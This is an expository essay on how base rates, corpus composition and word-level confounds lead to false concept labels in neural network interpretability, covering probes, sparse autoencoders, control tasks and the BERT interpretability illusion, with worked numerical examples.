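# How base rates and data composition produce false concept labels in neural network interpretability

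## How a concept label is made, and where base rates enter

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a neural network, and much of it consists of giving human-readable names to parts of the network. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, for example, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) named units inside Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet after the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in code and deception. Such a name is called a concept label, and it is usually based on the observation that the unit responds to text in which the concept appears. The observation can be accurate while the label is wrong, because few concepts occur evenly across all text. Novels contain more deception than instruction manuals do, so a unit that responds to novels will tend to respond to passages that contain deception, even if deception has no effect on it.

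A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, the activations, which depend on that token and the text before it. This list is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number. A neuron is a single unit whose output is one of these numbers. A direction is any vector in the space, and a token's score along a direction is the dot product of its activation vector and the direction, calculated by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Researchers give neurons and directions concept labels, mostly by training a probe, by subtracting the average activations on one set of prompts from the average on another, or by having a language model describe the texts on which a unit is most active.

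### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from the network's activations. The researcher collects texts, marks which of them have the property, runs them through the network without changing it, and trains the classifier on the resulting activations. Most probes are linear. A linear probe learns a vector *w*, takes the dot product of *w* with each activation vector, and converts the result into a probability. Training adjusts *w* until the probabilities fit the marks as closely as possible.

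The probe's score on new texts measures how well a classifier can predict the property from the activations in that dataset. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks what to compare that score with. Some researchers compare it with always guessing the most common label, and others with a probe on simpler word representations or on a network with random weights. If 88% of the test texts have the same label, a probe that scores 87.8 does slightly worse than guessing that label every time without using the activations.

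A label such as "this layer represents deception" implies, at a minimum, that the activations contain information about deception. Readers can easily take it to mean that the network also uses that information, which is a stronger claim. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference with human vision. Researchers can decode an object's category from wide areas of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise it. To test the stronger claim, they propose removing or changing the information and checking whether later computation changes as expected. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats inferring "computed" from "decodable" as a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made. Even the weaker claim can be false, because the probe may have learned something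 that merely accompanies deception in the training texts, or may have memorised individual words, which control tasks with random labels can reveal.

### Directions from a difference of means

A difference of means needs no training. The researcher takes one set of prompts with the concept and one without it, averages the activations over each set, and subtracts:

*w* = mean(activations with the concept) − mean(activations without it)

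The resulting direction contains everything that differs on average between the two sets. The label names one of those differences.

How much the positive and negative examples differ apart from the concept depends on how the researcher built the two sets. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods of detecting concepts in Google's Gemma-2 models, using 144 training examples per concept, half positive and half negative. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples, in a genre suited to the concept and under instructions to include it. The Gemma model wrote the negative examples, from prompts spread over prose, code and mathematics. The two sets therefore differed in author and genre as well as in the concept. Averaged over 500 concepts per setting, the difference of means scored 0.942 and linear probes 0.940, on a scale (AUROC, explained below) where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.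 A classifier that used only word counts, and no activations, scored 0.914. The detection score alone therefore can't distinguish a direction for the concept from a direction for the vocabulary of one set of examples. The directions may still be correct, since many concepts do show in the words.

Minimal pairs, sentences that match except for the concept, leave fewer such differences. In *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), an AI agent wrote 25 minimal-pair sentences for each concept and took the difference of means. The resulting directions detected concepts better than the units of a sparse autoencoder did, and the gap was largest on negative examples where surface cues didn't help.

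### Sparse autoencoders and auto-interpretation

Probes and differences of means begin with a concept that the researcher has chosen. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) begins with the activations and leaves the naming until afterwards. It is a second, smaller model that learns to rewrite each activation vector *x* as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁(*x*)*d*₁ + *f*₂(*x*)*d*₂ + …

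Here *b* is a fixed offset, each *d* is a direction in the dictionary, and each *f*(*x*) is the strength, zero or more, of that direction's contribution. Training penalises reconstruction error and the total strength in use, and the second penalty pushes most strengths to zero. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million entries, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Each entry is called a latent (many papers say "feature"). A latent fires on a token when its strength is above zero, and its firing rate is the share of tokens on which it fires.

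Training identifies each latent only by a number. To name one, researchers look at its top-activating examples, the texts on which it fires most strongly; Templeton and colleagues displayed examples from the top 20. Nobody can read the examples for millions of latents, so researchers use a language model to read them and propose labels, a method called auto-interpretation. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, gave a model ten random phrases on which the latent fired and ten on which it did not, and asked for a label that captured what the firing phrases shared. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gave the model up to ten top-activating examples and five from each quarter of the range of nonzero activations.

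Another model then tests the label by using it to predict where the latent will fire. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) describes a detection test in which this model must tell top-activating sequences from random ones on which the latent does not fire. A good score means that the label separates these two groups of text. But labeling a latent with a concept implies more than this, that the concept is what makes the latent fire in any text.

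A single corpus may not be enough to distinguish a correct label from one that merely fits that corpus. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a latent that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the corpus follows "Hello", the pipeline will produce the label "Tom", and that label will score perfectly on the same corpus. Scores also vary with the setup. Van der Ben and colleagues repeated the procedure on two models with different corpora, random draws of examples, explaining models and wordings, and these choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did. They suggest, reasonably, that some of the differences between corpora are real, since a latent may be specific to one kind of text. That explanation is less plausible for the Pile and C4, because both are general text collections, yet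 the ten best-scoring latents on each overlapped less than expected by chance.

Labels made this way can describe their latents poorly. The concepts in *AxBench* were auto-interpretation labels. When Wu and colleagues used each latent to detect the concept in its own label, the average score was 0.695, far below the score from word counts. They attributed the low score at least partly to the labels.

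### Two conditional probabilities, and lift

A list of top-activating examples gives evidence about how often the concept is present when the latent fires. This is P(concept | firing), which Templeton and colleagues call specificity and statisticians call precision. The reverse quantity, P(firing | concept), is how often the latent fires when the concept is present, and is called sensitivity or recall. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports both for each latent, which is possible because its data are synthetic and the true concepts are known. Recall is harder to measure on real text, because the examples on which a latent fires don't include the cases where the concept was present but the latent didn't fire.

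Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, estimated a latent's sensitivity by having a language model write new texts similar to the latent's activating examples and counting how many made it fire. Of 1,347 latents whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts and 23 on a fifth or fewer. When a new text failed to make a latent fire, human judges usually could not distinguish it from the latent's real examples. A latent labeled "harmful requests" may thus fire only on harmful requests and still miss most of them.

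Bayes' rule connects the two probabilities:

P(concept | firing) = P(firing | concept) × P(concept) / P(firing)

P(concept) is the base rate, the share of all passages that contain the concept. If a latent is unrelated to the concept, P(firing | concept) equals P(firing), the two cancel, and P(concept | firing) is the base rate. A concept present in 30% of passages will therefore appear in about 30% of the passages on which an unrelated latent fires. On average, six of the latent's top 20 examples will contain the concept, and the chance that none do is below one in a thousand, so a reader looking for the concept will almost certainly find it.

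The risk of a false label grows with the size of the dictionary. If 1,024 latents are all unrelated to a concept present in 30% of passages, and each latent's ten top examples behave like independent draws, about eleven latents will show the concept in seven or more of their ten examples. For a concept present in 2% of passages, this practically never happens. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) notes that in a dictionary of the same size, trained on a physics model, some latents may look strongly associated with a concept purely by chance.

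The natural correction is lift, also called enrichment:

lift = P(concept | firing) / P(concept)

Chance produces a lift of 1, and a lift of 2 means the concept is twice as common where the latent fires as in the corpus at large. Lift can't exceed one divided by the base rate, so a concept present in half of all passages can't have a lift above 2. For simple labels such as "Arabic script", Anthropic's researchers had earlier made a similar comparison between the tokens in question and the rest of the vocabulary. For abstract concepts, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate from 0 to 3 how well a text matched the label, with 0 for text irrelevant "relative to the base distribution of the internet", which left the model to judge the base rate itself.

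### Fiction and manuals

Lift deals with the base rate of the concept. It doesn't deal with where in the corpus the concept occurs, as an invented example shows. Half of a corpus is fiction, where 30% of passages involve deception, and half is manuals, where 2% do. A latent fires on 20% of the fiction and 1% of the manuals. Within each genre, it fires independently of deception. For 10,000 passages the expected counts are:

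| | Fiction | Manuals | Whole corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Passages with deception | 1,500 (30%) | 100 (2%) | 1,600 (16%) |
| Passages where the latent fires | 1,000 (20%) | 50 (1%) | 1,050 (10.5%) |
| Firing passages with deception | 300 | 1 | 301 |
| Deception as a share of firing passages | 30% | 2% | 28.7% |

Within fiction and within manuals, deception makes no difference to how often the latent fires. It fires on 30% of fiction passages and 2% of manual passages, whether or not they contain deception. Across the whole corpus, however, it fires on 18.8% of passages with deception and 8.9% of those without. Deception also occurs in 28.7% of the firing passages against 16% of the corpus, a lift of 1.8. A researcher who saw only the last column would have a reasonable case for the label "deception".

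Genre produces the whole effect. It is a confound, a property that varies with the concept in the data and could produce the same result. The corpus and the firing passages differ in composition, which is the mix of genres, sources, lengths, formats and words in a set of texts. Fiction makes up 50% of the corpus and 95% of the firing passages.

The fair comparison is therefore with passages that have the same composition as the firing ones. One can draw 1,000 passages of fiction and 50 of manuals at random, ignoring the latent, and count the cases of deception. Over many repeats, the counts will centre on 301 and mostly fall within about 13 of it. These counts form a matched null, the distribution of a score when the link to the concept is broken but the suspected confounds are unchanged. The latent's count of 301 is in the middle of this distribution, and its lift against the matched passages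 is 1. If the 1,050 passages are instead drawn from the whole corpus, the counts centre on 168 with a standard deviation of about 11. The latent's count is then some twelve standard deviations above the centre, which looks like an overwhelming result and would look stronger still with more text.

A base-rate error is using the wrong chance level, such as counting deception in more than a quarter of the firing passages as evidence without checking how common deception is in the corpus. Someone who computes the lift correctly can still make a composition error by using a comparison set with a different mix of passages. Fixing the base-rate error does not fix the composition error, and in this example it leaves a lift of 1.8 that looks like a careful result. A matched null protects only against confounds that someone has identified and measured.

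Real corpora have this structure. In a sample of the Pile, Jiang and colleagues looked for pairs of latents that fired on the same documents more often than their separate frequencies would predict, using a logarithmic measure related to lift. Latents for questions and answers fired together with latents for software, and latents for biography with latents for category listings. The texts behind these pairs came from two major sources of the Pile, StackExchange (a question-and-answer site popular with programmers) and Wikipedia (whose articles carry category listings).

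### What AUROC corrects and what it leaves

Many studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, instead of lift. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on how rare the positives are, because each comparison uses one positive and one negative case.

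Precision changes with the base rate even when AUROC stays the same. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes a hypothetical defence against impostors that stops 90% of attacks and lets 99% of harmless interactions pass. When 1% of interactions are attacks, 47.6% of its interventions are correct, but when 0.1% are attacks, only 8.3% are. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), a real detector with an AUROC of 0.879 raised about twelve false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks. For the same reason, a deception probe with a high AUROC on a balanced test set may be wrong most of the time when it fires on ordinary text.

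AUROC thus solves one base-rate problem, though only in the score, and it does not correct composition errors. In the corpus of fiction and manuals, about 94% of the deceptive passages are fiction, against 42% of the honest ones, so a probe that recognises only fiction would reach an AUROC of 0.76 for deception. Within either genre it would score 0.5. If the researcher took the deceptive examples only from fiction and the honest ones only from manuals, it would score 1. On the original mixed corpus, the difference of means between deceptive and honest passages would contain about half of the average difference between fiction and manuals, even if the network did not represent deception at all.

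Auto-interpretation scores have the same weakness because their negative examples are drawn at random. With a flawless judge, the label "deception" would get an AUROC of 0.57 in the detection test for the invented latent, which is above chance only because of genre. The label "fiction" would get 0.75. A modest score for one label is therefore weak evidence until someone has scored rival labels. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* adds a harder test, using negative examples where the latent does not fire but a latent with a similar direction does.

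### The same problem in brain imaging

Neuroscientists encountered this problem earlier in reverse inference, which means concluding from activity in a brain region that a particular mental process is occurring. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, Poldrack (2006) used Bayes' rule and a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons to test the claim that activity in Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe, implies language. The region was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not. Language accounts for 45% of the comparisons with activity there, against a base rate of 27%, a lift of 1.7. If the prior probability of language is 50%, activity in the region raises it to 69%, which Poldrack considers weak evidence.

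Neurosynth, a later online database of imaging studies, provides separate maps of P(activation | term) and P(term | activation). *The “social brain” is highly sensitive* uses the P(term | activation) map to find regions specific to social information, because the other map may include regions that are active in almost every task. Both maps still depend on which studies are in the database. Poldrack had already listed as an open problem how much the selection of studies biases estimates from such a database.

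## Part-of-speech probes that memorise words

The first standard control for probes came from part-of-speech tagging, the task of marking each word in a text as a noun, a verb, a determiner and so on. A network that has learned some grammar should treat "walk" differently in "a long walk" and "they walk". Probes for part of speech score very well, but a probe can do this by memorising words, because most English words nearly always have the same tag. For example, it can label "the" a determiner every time, whatever the network has learned about determiners. Token identity (which word or piece of a word a vector belongs to) is therefore a confound.

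A part-of-speech probe can tag most words correctly without information about their context. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, probed ELMo, a 2018 language model that computes a vector for each word from its spelling and then adds information from the sentence in two further layers. Their probe tagged 93.7% of test words correctly from the vectors without context and 97.5% from the first contextual layer.

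### Random tags for every word

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how well a probe can memorise words. They used ELMo and the Penn Treebank, a corpus in which each word is labelled with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. They drew a random tag for each distinct word according to the tags' real frequencies, so "dog" might become a past-tense verb. They then gave every occurrence of a word the same random tag, regardless of the sentence, and trained a new probe of the same design on the same activations to predict these tags.

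This is a control task. ELMo can't have learned the random tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. It can only guess the tags of words missing from the training sentences. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
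| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers, 10 units each | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

The three full-sized probes score within a tenth of a point of each other on the real tags but differ by up to 22 points on the random tags. The probes with hidden layers, which can combine several properties of a vector, learned an arbitrary tag for almost every word, so their 97.3% is poor evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal. Shrinking the probes lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points on the real tags and by 7 to 12 points on the random tags. The usual remedy is dropout, which switches off random parts of a probe during training, but it did not reliably help. At a rate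 of 0.4, it lowered the largest probe's selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4.

Control accuracy measures how well a probe can memorise, so a probe with low selectivity may still be using grammatical information on the real task. Hewitt and Liang found one error that gives some evidence of what their probes did on that task. The probe with one hidden layer often tagged words like "Systems" in singular names such as "Environmental Systems Co." as plural proper nouns, and the linear probe did so much less. They suspected that the larger probe had created its own category by combining two simpler signals, ending in -s and being a name.

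### Which layer represents part of speech?

Ranking ELMo's two contextual layers by selectivity instead of accuracy also reversed their order. With the linear probe, the lower layer had higher accuracy than the upper one, 97.2% to 96.6%, but the upper layer had higher selectivity, 31.4 to 26.0. Hewitt and Liang also tested a network with random weights running on ELMo's context-free word vectors. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.1% on this untrained network and 97.0% on ELMo's upper layer, but its selectivity was only 1.6 on the untrained network, compared with 8.8 on the upper layer. Accuracy alone might have suggested that the upper layer had learned nothing about parts of speech. Their explanation was that probes use word identity, which is easier to read from the lower layer and the untrained network than from the upper layer.

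That explanation was about half right. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) measured how much information a layer adds beyond the word itself. They trained one probe on the context-free word vector and another on that vector joined to the layer's activations, then compared their performance. ELMo's lower layer added 0.22 bits of information about the part-of-speech tag, and its upper layer added 0.20. When they instead compared a probe on the layer alone with one on the word vector, the differences were 0.20 bits for the lower layer and 0.16 for the upper. The lower layer is ahead on both measures, so the ranking by selectivity was wrong about grammatical information, but its lead halves when the probe also has the word vector. In RoBERTa, a later, twelve-layer model, part-of-speech information appeared to decay in the later layers. Only the information already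 available from the word had decayed, while the information added by context lasted much deeper into the network.

### The objection to random tags

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) agreed that probes need controls but objected to control tasks. In English "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. This removes the ambiguity that makes tagging depend on grammar, so the ideal solution is a lookup table that returns the tag seen in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours those that are bad at memorising. The paper asked "why should we punish memorization?", given that knowing a language involves memorising many words.

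They also made a more radical argument. If probing means estimating how much information the activations carry about the tags, then a better probe always gives a better estimate, and there is no difference between a network that encodes the tags and a probe that has learned them. A network almost never gives two different sentences identical activations, so in principle we could recover a sentence from its activations. The activations therefore carry exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence does, and we would learn about English from a perfect probe but nothing about the network.

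I find the reply by Hewitt and colleagues convincing.

 An encrypted document carries the same information as the plain text, yet only one of them is readable, and probing asks what a simple classifier can read. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the original distinction with a decomposition of the probe's loss:

loss = uncertainty about the tags − information in the activations + the probe's error in using it

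A low loss can come from informative activations or from a probe that fits the task well, and a control helps to separate the two. Zhu and Rudzicz showed that selectivity and Pimentel and colleagues' alternative, which uses context-free word vectors for comparison, have nearly the same error in theory. In practice the two criteria agreed only weakly, with a rank correlation between 0.09 and 0.16, depending on the language, across more than 10,000 probe settings. Zhu and Rudzicz counted this as high agreement because switching between accuracy and loss within a single criterion gave correlations just as low. With correlations this low, the two criteria will often lead to different choices of probe.

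The two sides agree on the confound. Pimentel and colleagues estimated that the uncertainty about an English part-of-speech tag is 3.61 bits, which falls to 0.64 bits given only the word and to 0.23 bits given the activations of BERT, a widely studied language model. BERT improved on good context-free word vectors in only five of eleven languages, and they concluded that part of speech is a poor task for studying how a network uses context.

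### When the network helps with the memorising

Accuracy on a control task measures the probe's ability to memorise only if nothing but the probe can learn the random tags. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case where this assumption fails. Instead of a classifier, they trained a prompt, a short series of vectors placed before the text, and had the language model GPT-2 produce the tag as its next token. The prompt reached 94.3% accuracy on real tags and 74.5% on random ones, a selectivity of 19.8. Selectivity was 24.4 for a probe with hidden layers and 40.8 for a linear probe, so the prompt appeared to memorise the most.

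Tests on a GPT-2 with random weights supported the opposite conclusion. The prompt scored 13.1% on the real tags, barely above the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag, so it could learn almost nothing by itself. The probe with hidden layers reached 47.9%. The prompt's accuracy on the random tags also fell, from 74.5% with the trained network to 7.7%, which means that the trained network had contributed much of the memorisation. Selectivity depends on both the probe and the network, so comparing it across different kinds of probe can mislead.

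Voita and Titov offered a measure that depends less on the choice of probe. They counted the bits needed to transmit the tags to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. On ELMo's lower contextual layer, a large probe scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, but the real tags took 85 kilobits and the random ones 470. On the context-free vectors, the random tags had higher accuracy than the real ones, 96.3% to 93.7%, but still took more bits, 267 kilobits to 163. Probes can memorise arbitrary tags, but doing so takes extra bits that accuracy does not measure.

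### What survives

Random tags remain useful as a warning. If a probe can learn them, its accuracy on the real tags needs other support, most directly a comparison with what the word alone predicts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, still takes the stronger reading, presenting high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

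In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for Meta's Llama-3-8B. Accuracy was 0.88 on real tags and 0.54 on random ones, and they concluded that word identity plays a minor role. But a probe on the model's input embeddings, which contain no context, also scored 0.88, so the latents' score could come from word identity alone. Bondielli and colleagues also point out that a handful of latents for particular word forms could cover a small class such as determiners. A group of latents labeled "determiner" might consist of one for "the" and another for "a".

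The method also doesn't suit every task. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, used random tags for six languages and found positive selectivity in every layer for all except Igbo. A random label per word makes no sense for classifying whole news articles by topic, so for that task they compared their probes with probes on an untrained network.

### Word categories against matched tokens

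Random tags test for memorised words, but not for properties that many words share, the most important of which is frequency. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) recounts earlier work on BERT, which found that rare words occupy more identifiable and less varied regions of its embedding space. Networks also learn frequency early. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) followed twelve properties of words through the training of two models from Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints (copies saved during training). It measured how strongly the training loss acted on the direction for each property, beyond its effect on a control direction. For most properties the measure stayed near zero during the first 32 steps, but for token frequency it rose from step 16. If the words in a category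 are rarer than average, a probe for that category may be detecting rarity instead.

Probes trained on whole sentences can have a similar problem. Language models tend to give grammatical sentences a higher probability, so a probe for grammaticality may be detecting probability instead. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tests for this by fitting probes to data in which the grammatical sentences are the improbable ones.

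*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used matched tokens to study words in Pythia-160M's unembedding matrix, which has one row for each vocabulary token. The model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final activation vector and that token's row. The probes classified these rows, so the results concern the model's output weights, not its activations. The categories came from WordNet, a database that sorts English words by meaning, and 35 of them, such as nouns for animals, had at least 20 usable tokens. For each category, a linear probe was trained on two thirds of the rows and tested on identifying the category's tokens in the remaining third. Performance was measured by balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on members and non-members and is 0.5 at chance.

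The two classes differed in more than meaning. The members were all whole words of at least three letters, while the non-members were the rest of the vocabulary, including numbers, punctuation and fragments of words. A probe that merely recognised whole words would beat chance in every category. He and colleagues therefore sorted the tokens into bins by frequency, length in characters, vector norm (the length of the row as a vector), whether the token begins with a space, and token class, such as lowercase word, number or punctuation. They then ran three controls:

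- a probe that had only these properties and no rows;
- probes for random sets of tokens drawn from the same bins as the category's members;
- probes trained after shuffling the category labels within each bin.

Suppose a bin contains 50 tokens, four of them labelled "animal". Shuffling the labels within the bin still leaves four tokens labelled "animal", but they are now chosen at random. Repeating the shuffle gives a null distribution that controls for frequency, length and the other binned properties. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses the same method but shuffles within positions instead of bins.

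He and colleagues shuffled the labels 20 times per category, which limits how small a p-value can be. If the real labels are no better than shuffled ones, the real score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 21 scores. Its chance of coming first is 1/21, or about 0.048, and the p-value can't be lower than that, however large the margin. With 35 categories, one or two would come first by luck. The simplest correction for 35 tests divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 35, and reaching that threshold would take at least 699 shuffles per category. The evidence is therefore how many categories beat the controls, and by how much.

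By step 512 of the 143,000 training steps, 33 of the 35 categories scored above the 95th percentile of both the random sets and the shuffled labels, and by step 1,000 all 35 did. Median accuracy rose from 0.499 before training to 0.874 at the end. The probe without rows predicted some categories well early in training, but from step 512 the probe with rows had a higher median score. Frequency and the other binned properties can't explain these results.

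The probes could still benefit from memorising words, because the vocabulary has separate tokens for "dog", "Dog" and "dog" with a leading space, and 37% of the category members in the test set had such a variant in the training set. When He and colleagues kept all variants of a word on the same side of the split, the final median fell to 0.841. The category of nouns for relations fell to 0.500 at every checkpoint, because its 24 tokens came from 14 words and the probe had relied on variants of words in its training set. With the new split, 32 categories passed against the original controls at step 512, and 34 passed from step 1,000 onwards.

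The bins also leave out part of speech. The random sets mix nouns with verbs and adjectives, so a probe could beat them in the animal test just by recognising nouns. Drawing the matched tokens from other categories of noun would show how much of the score is specific to animals.

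## A BERT neuron whose label changes with the dataset

A label that holds after controlling for word frequency and length can still be wrong on another set of texts. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) searched BERT for neurons with human-readable meanings and found many, but the meanings often changed with the corpus.

Bolukbasi and colleagues ran the standard base BERT model, without further training, on 624,712 sentences from four corpora: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels. BERT places a special token before each sentence. They used that token's final activations, a vector of 768 numbers, to represent the whole sentence, and treated each number as one neuron. For each neuron, they sorted a corpus by activation and read the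 top sentences.

On Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and others. In the question-answering passages, they began with a date and reported an event, such as an air battle in September 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking objects out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. A researcher with only one of these corpora could reasonably have labeled the neuron "song meanings", "historical events" or "taking something out".

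To measure how common such patterns were, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top ten sentences for neurons with the top ten for random directions and with ten random sentences. Two annotators judged each set, knowing its corpus but not how the sentences had been chosen.

| Ten sentences from | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top of a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) |
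| The top of a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 (18%) |
| A random draw | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) |

People easily see patterns in randomly drawn sentences. Counting each annotator separately, they saw one in about a third of these sets. They saw patterns much more often in the top-activating sentences, but as often for random directions as for neurons. A pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is therefore no evidence that the network uses that neuron for a concept. Similarly, high auto-interpretation scores are weak evidence if networks with random weights can also reach them. Across the four corpora, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

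### How the corpus selects the pattern

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the changing patterns partly to where the corpora lie in BERT's activation space. A linear classifier could tell the four corpora apart with high accuracy, so the top sentences from each come from different regions. Within a region, BERT places similar sentences close together, and the sentences farthest in some direction are often neighbours. To test this explanation, they compared the distances among top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The two distributions overlapped more when annotators had seen a pattern (0.026, against 0.010 when they had not). This supports the explanation, although 0.026 is small on a scale from 0 to 1.

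The proportions of a corpus matter as well as its topics. Suppose that in an invented corpus of 100,000 sentences, a neuron's activations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 for sentences about music and 0 for the rest. If 1% of the sentences are about music, two or three of the ten with the highest activations will be. If 10% are, about eight will be. The neuron responds to music in the same way in both corpora, but a reader would label it "music" only in the second, even though music is more overrepresented in the top ten of the first (a lift of about 26, against 8).

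A few unusual sentences can also take up many of the top-ten places. In the Quora dataset, the 1% of sentences farthest from all the others took 48% of these places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. These outliers don't fully explain the illusion, because it persisted after Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the farthest 10% of sentences.

They distinguish three ways in which BERT might represent a concept:

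- A global concept has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving along it leads to more sentences with the concept.
- A dataset-level concept has a direction that works only in the region where one corpus lies.
- A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences, with no direction along which the concept becomes steadily more common.

To look for directions of the first two kinds, they divided each corpus into fifths by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of each of 915 common tokens rose or fell steadily from one fifth to the next. Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed one in all four corpora. That is more than the 0.5% expected if the trends in each corpus were independent (the product of the four separate rates), so BERT does seem to have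 some global directions. But most trends in any one corpus are missing from at least one of the others.

### The same neurons, labeled with two sets of images

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found the same problem in a vision model that classifies scenes. They labeled its neurons with Network Dissection, which picks the annotated concept whose image regions overlap most with a neuron's strongest activations. They did this separately with two image collections, ADE20k and Pascal. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels. Neuron 239 was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The label from one collection usually scored below the method's threshold on the other, which suggests that most of these neurons were not responding to both concepts.

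Ramaswamy and colleagues also trained a direction for each of 32 concepts on each collection. The directions detected their concepts well, with an average AUROC above 0.85, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The researchers suspect that the composition of the collections is responsible. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. When the researchers used concepts to explain the model's "corn field" predictions, "dog" was among the top concepts with Pascal but not with ADE20k.

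Some researchers recommend labeling neurons on data similar to the model's training data. This advice has limits for BERT, which was trained on both Wikipedia and novels, because neuron 221 showed different patterns on the two. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets, which seems safer.

Resampling a single dataset is a weaker test than using different datasets. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses resampled data to produce a set of possible concepts for each neuron, with a guarantee on the probability that the set includes the true one. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) repeats the selection of neurons on resampled data and treats an average overlap below 0.7 as a sign that the selection depends on the composition of the data. But every resample of Quora questions still consists of Quora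 questions, so neuron 221 could be labeled "song meanings" each time. *Hallucination Neurons* also repeats the selection on other datasets and models.

### Metrics that miss a wrong label

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (*Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, 2025) believe the BERT illusion also arose because Bolukbasi and colleagues looked only at the strongest activations. The top ten sentences give evidence only about P(concept | firing), not about how often neuron 221 fires when a question is about songs.

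Their framework reduces the evaluation of a label to two lists covering the same inputs. One list gives the neuron's activation on each input, and the other records whether the concept is present. A metric turns the two lists into a score. Evaluations also differ in the dataset, in who or what judges the concept, and in whether they treat a whole text or a single token as one input. Oikarinen and colleagues fitted evaluations from 19 studies into this scheme and compared 18 metrics, including:

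- F1, the harmonic mean of P(concept | firing) and P(firing | concept);
- intersection-over-union (IoU), the number of inputs with both the concept and firing, divided by the number with at least one of them;
- AUPRC, the area under a curve that plots precision against recall.

A neuron that fires on pictures of pets illustrates the problem. For the label "animal", P(concept | firing) is 1, because every pet is an animal. For the label "dog", P(firing | concept) is 1, because every dog is a pet. Only the label "pet" gets a perfect IoU score.

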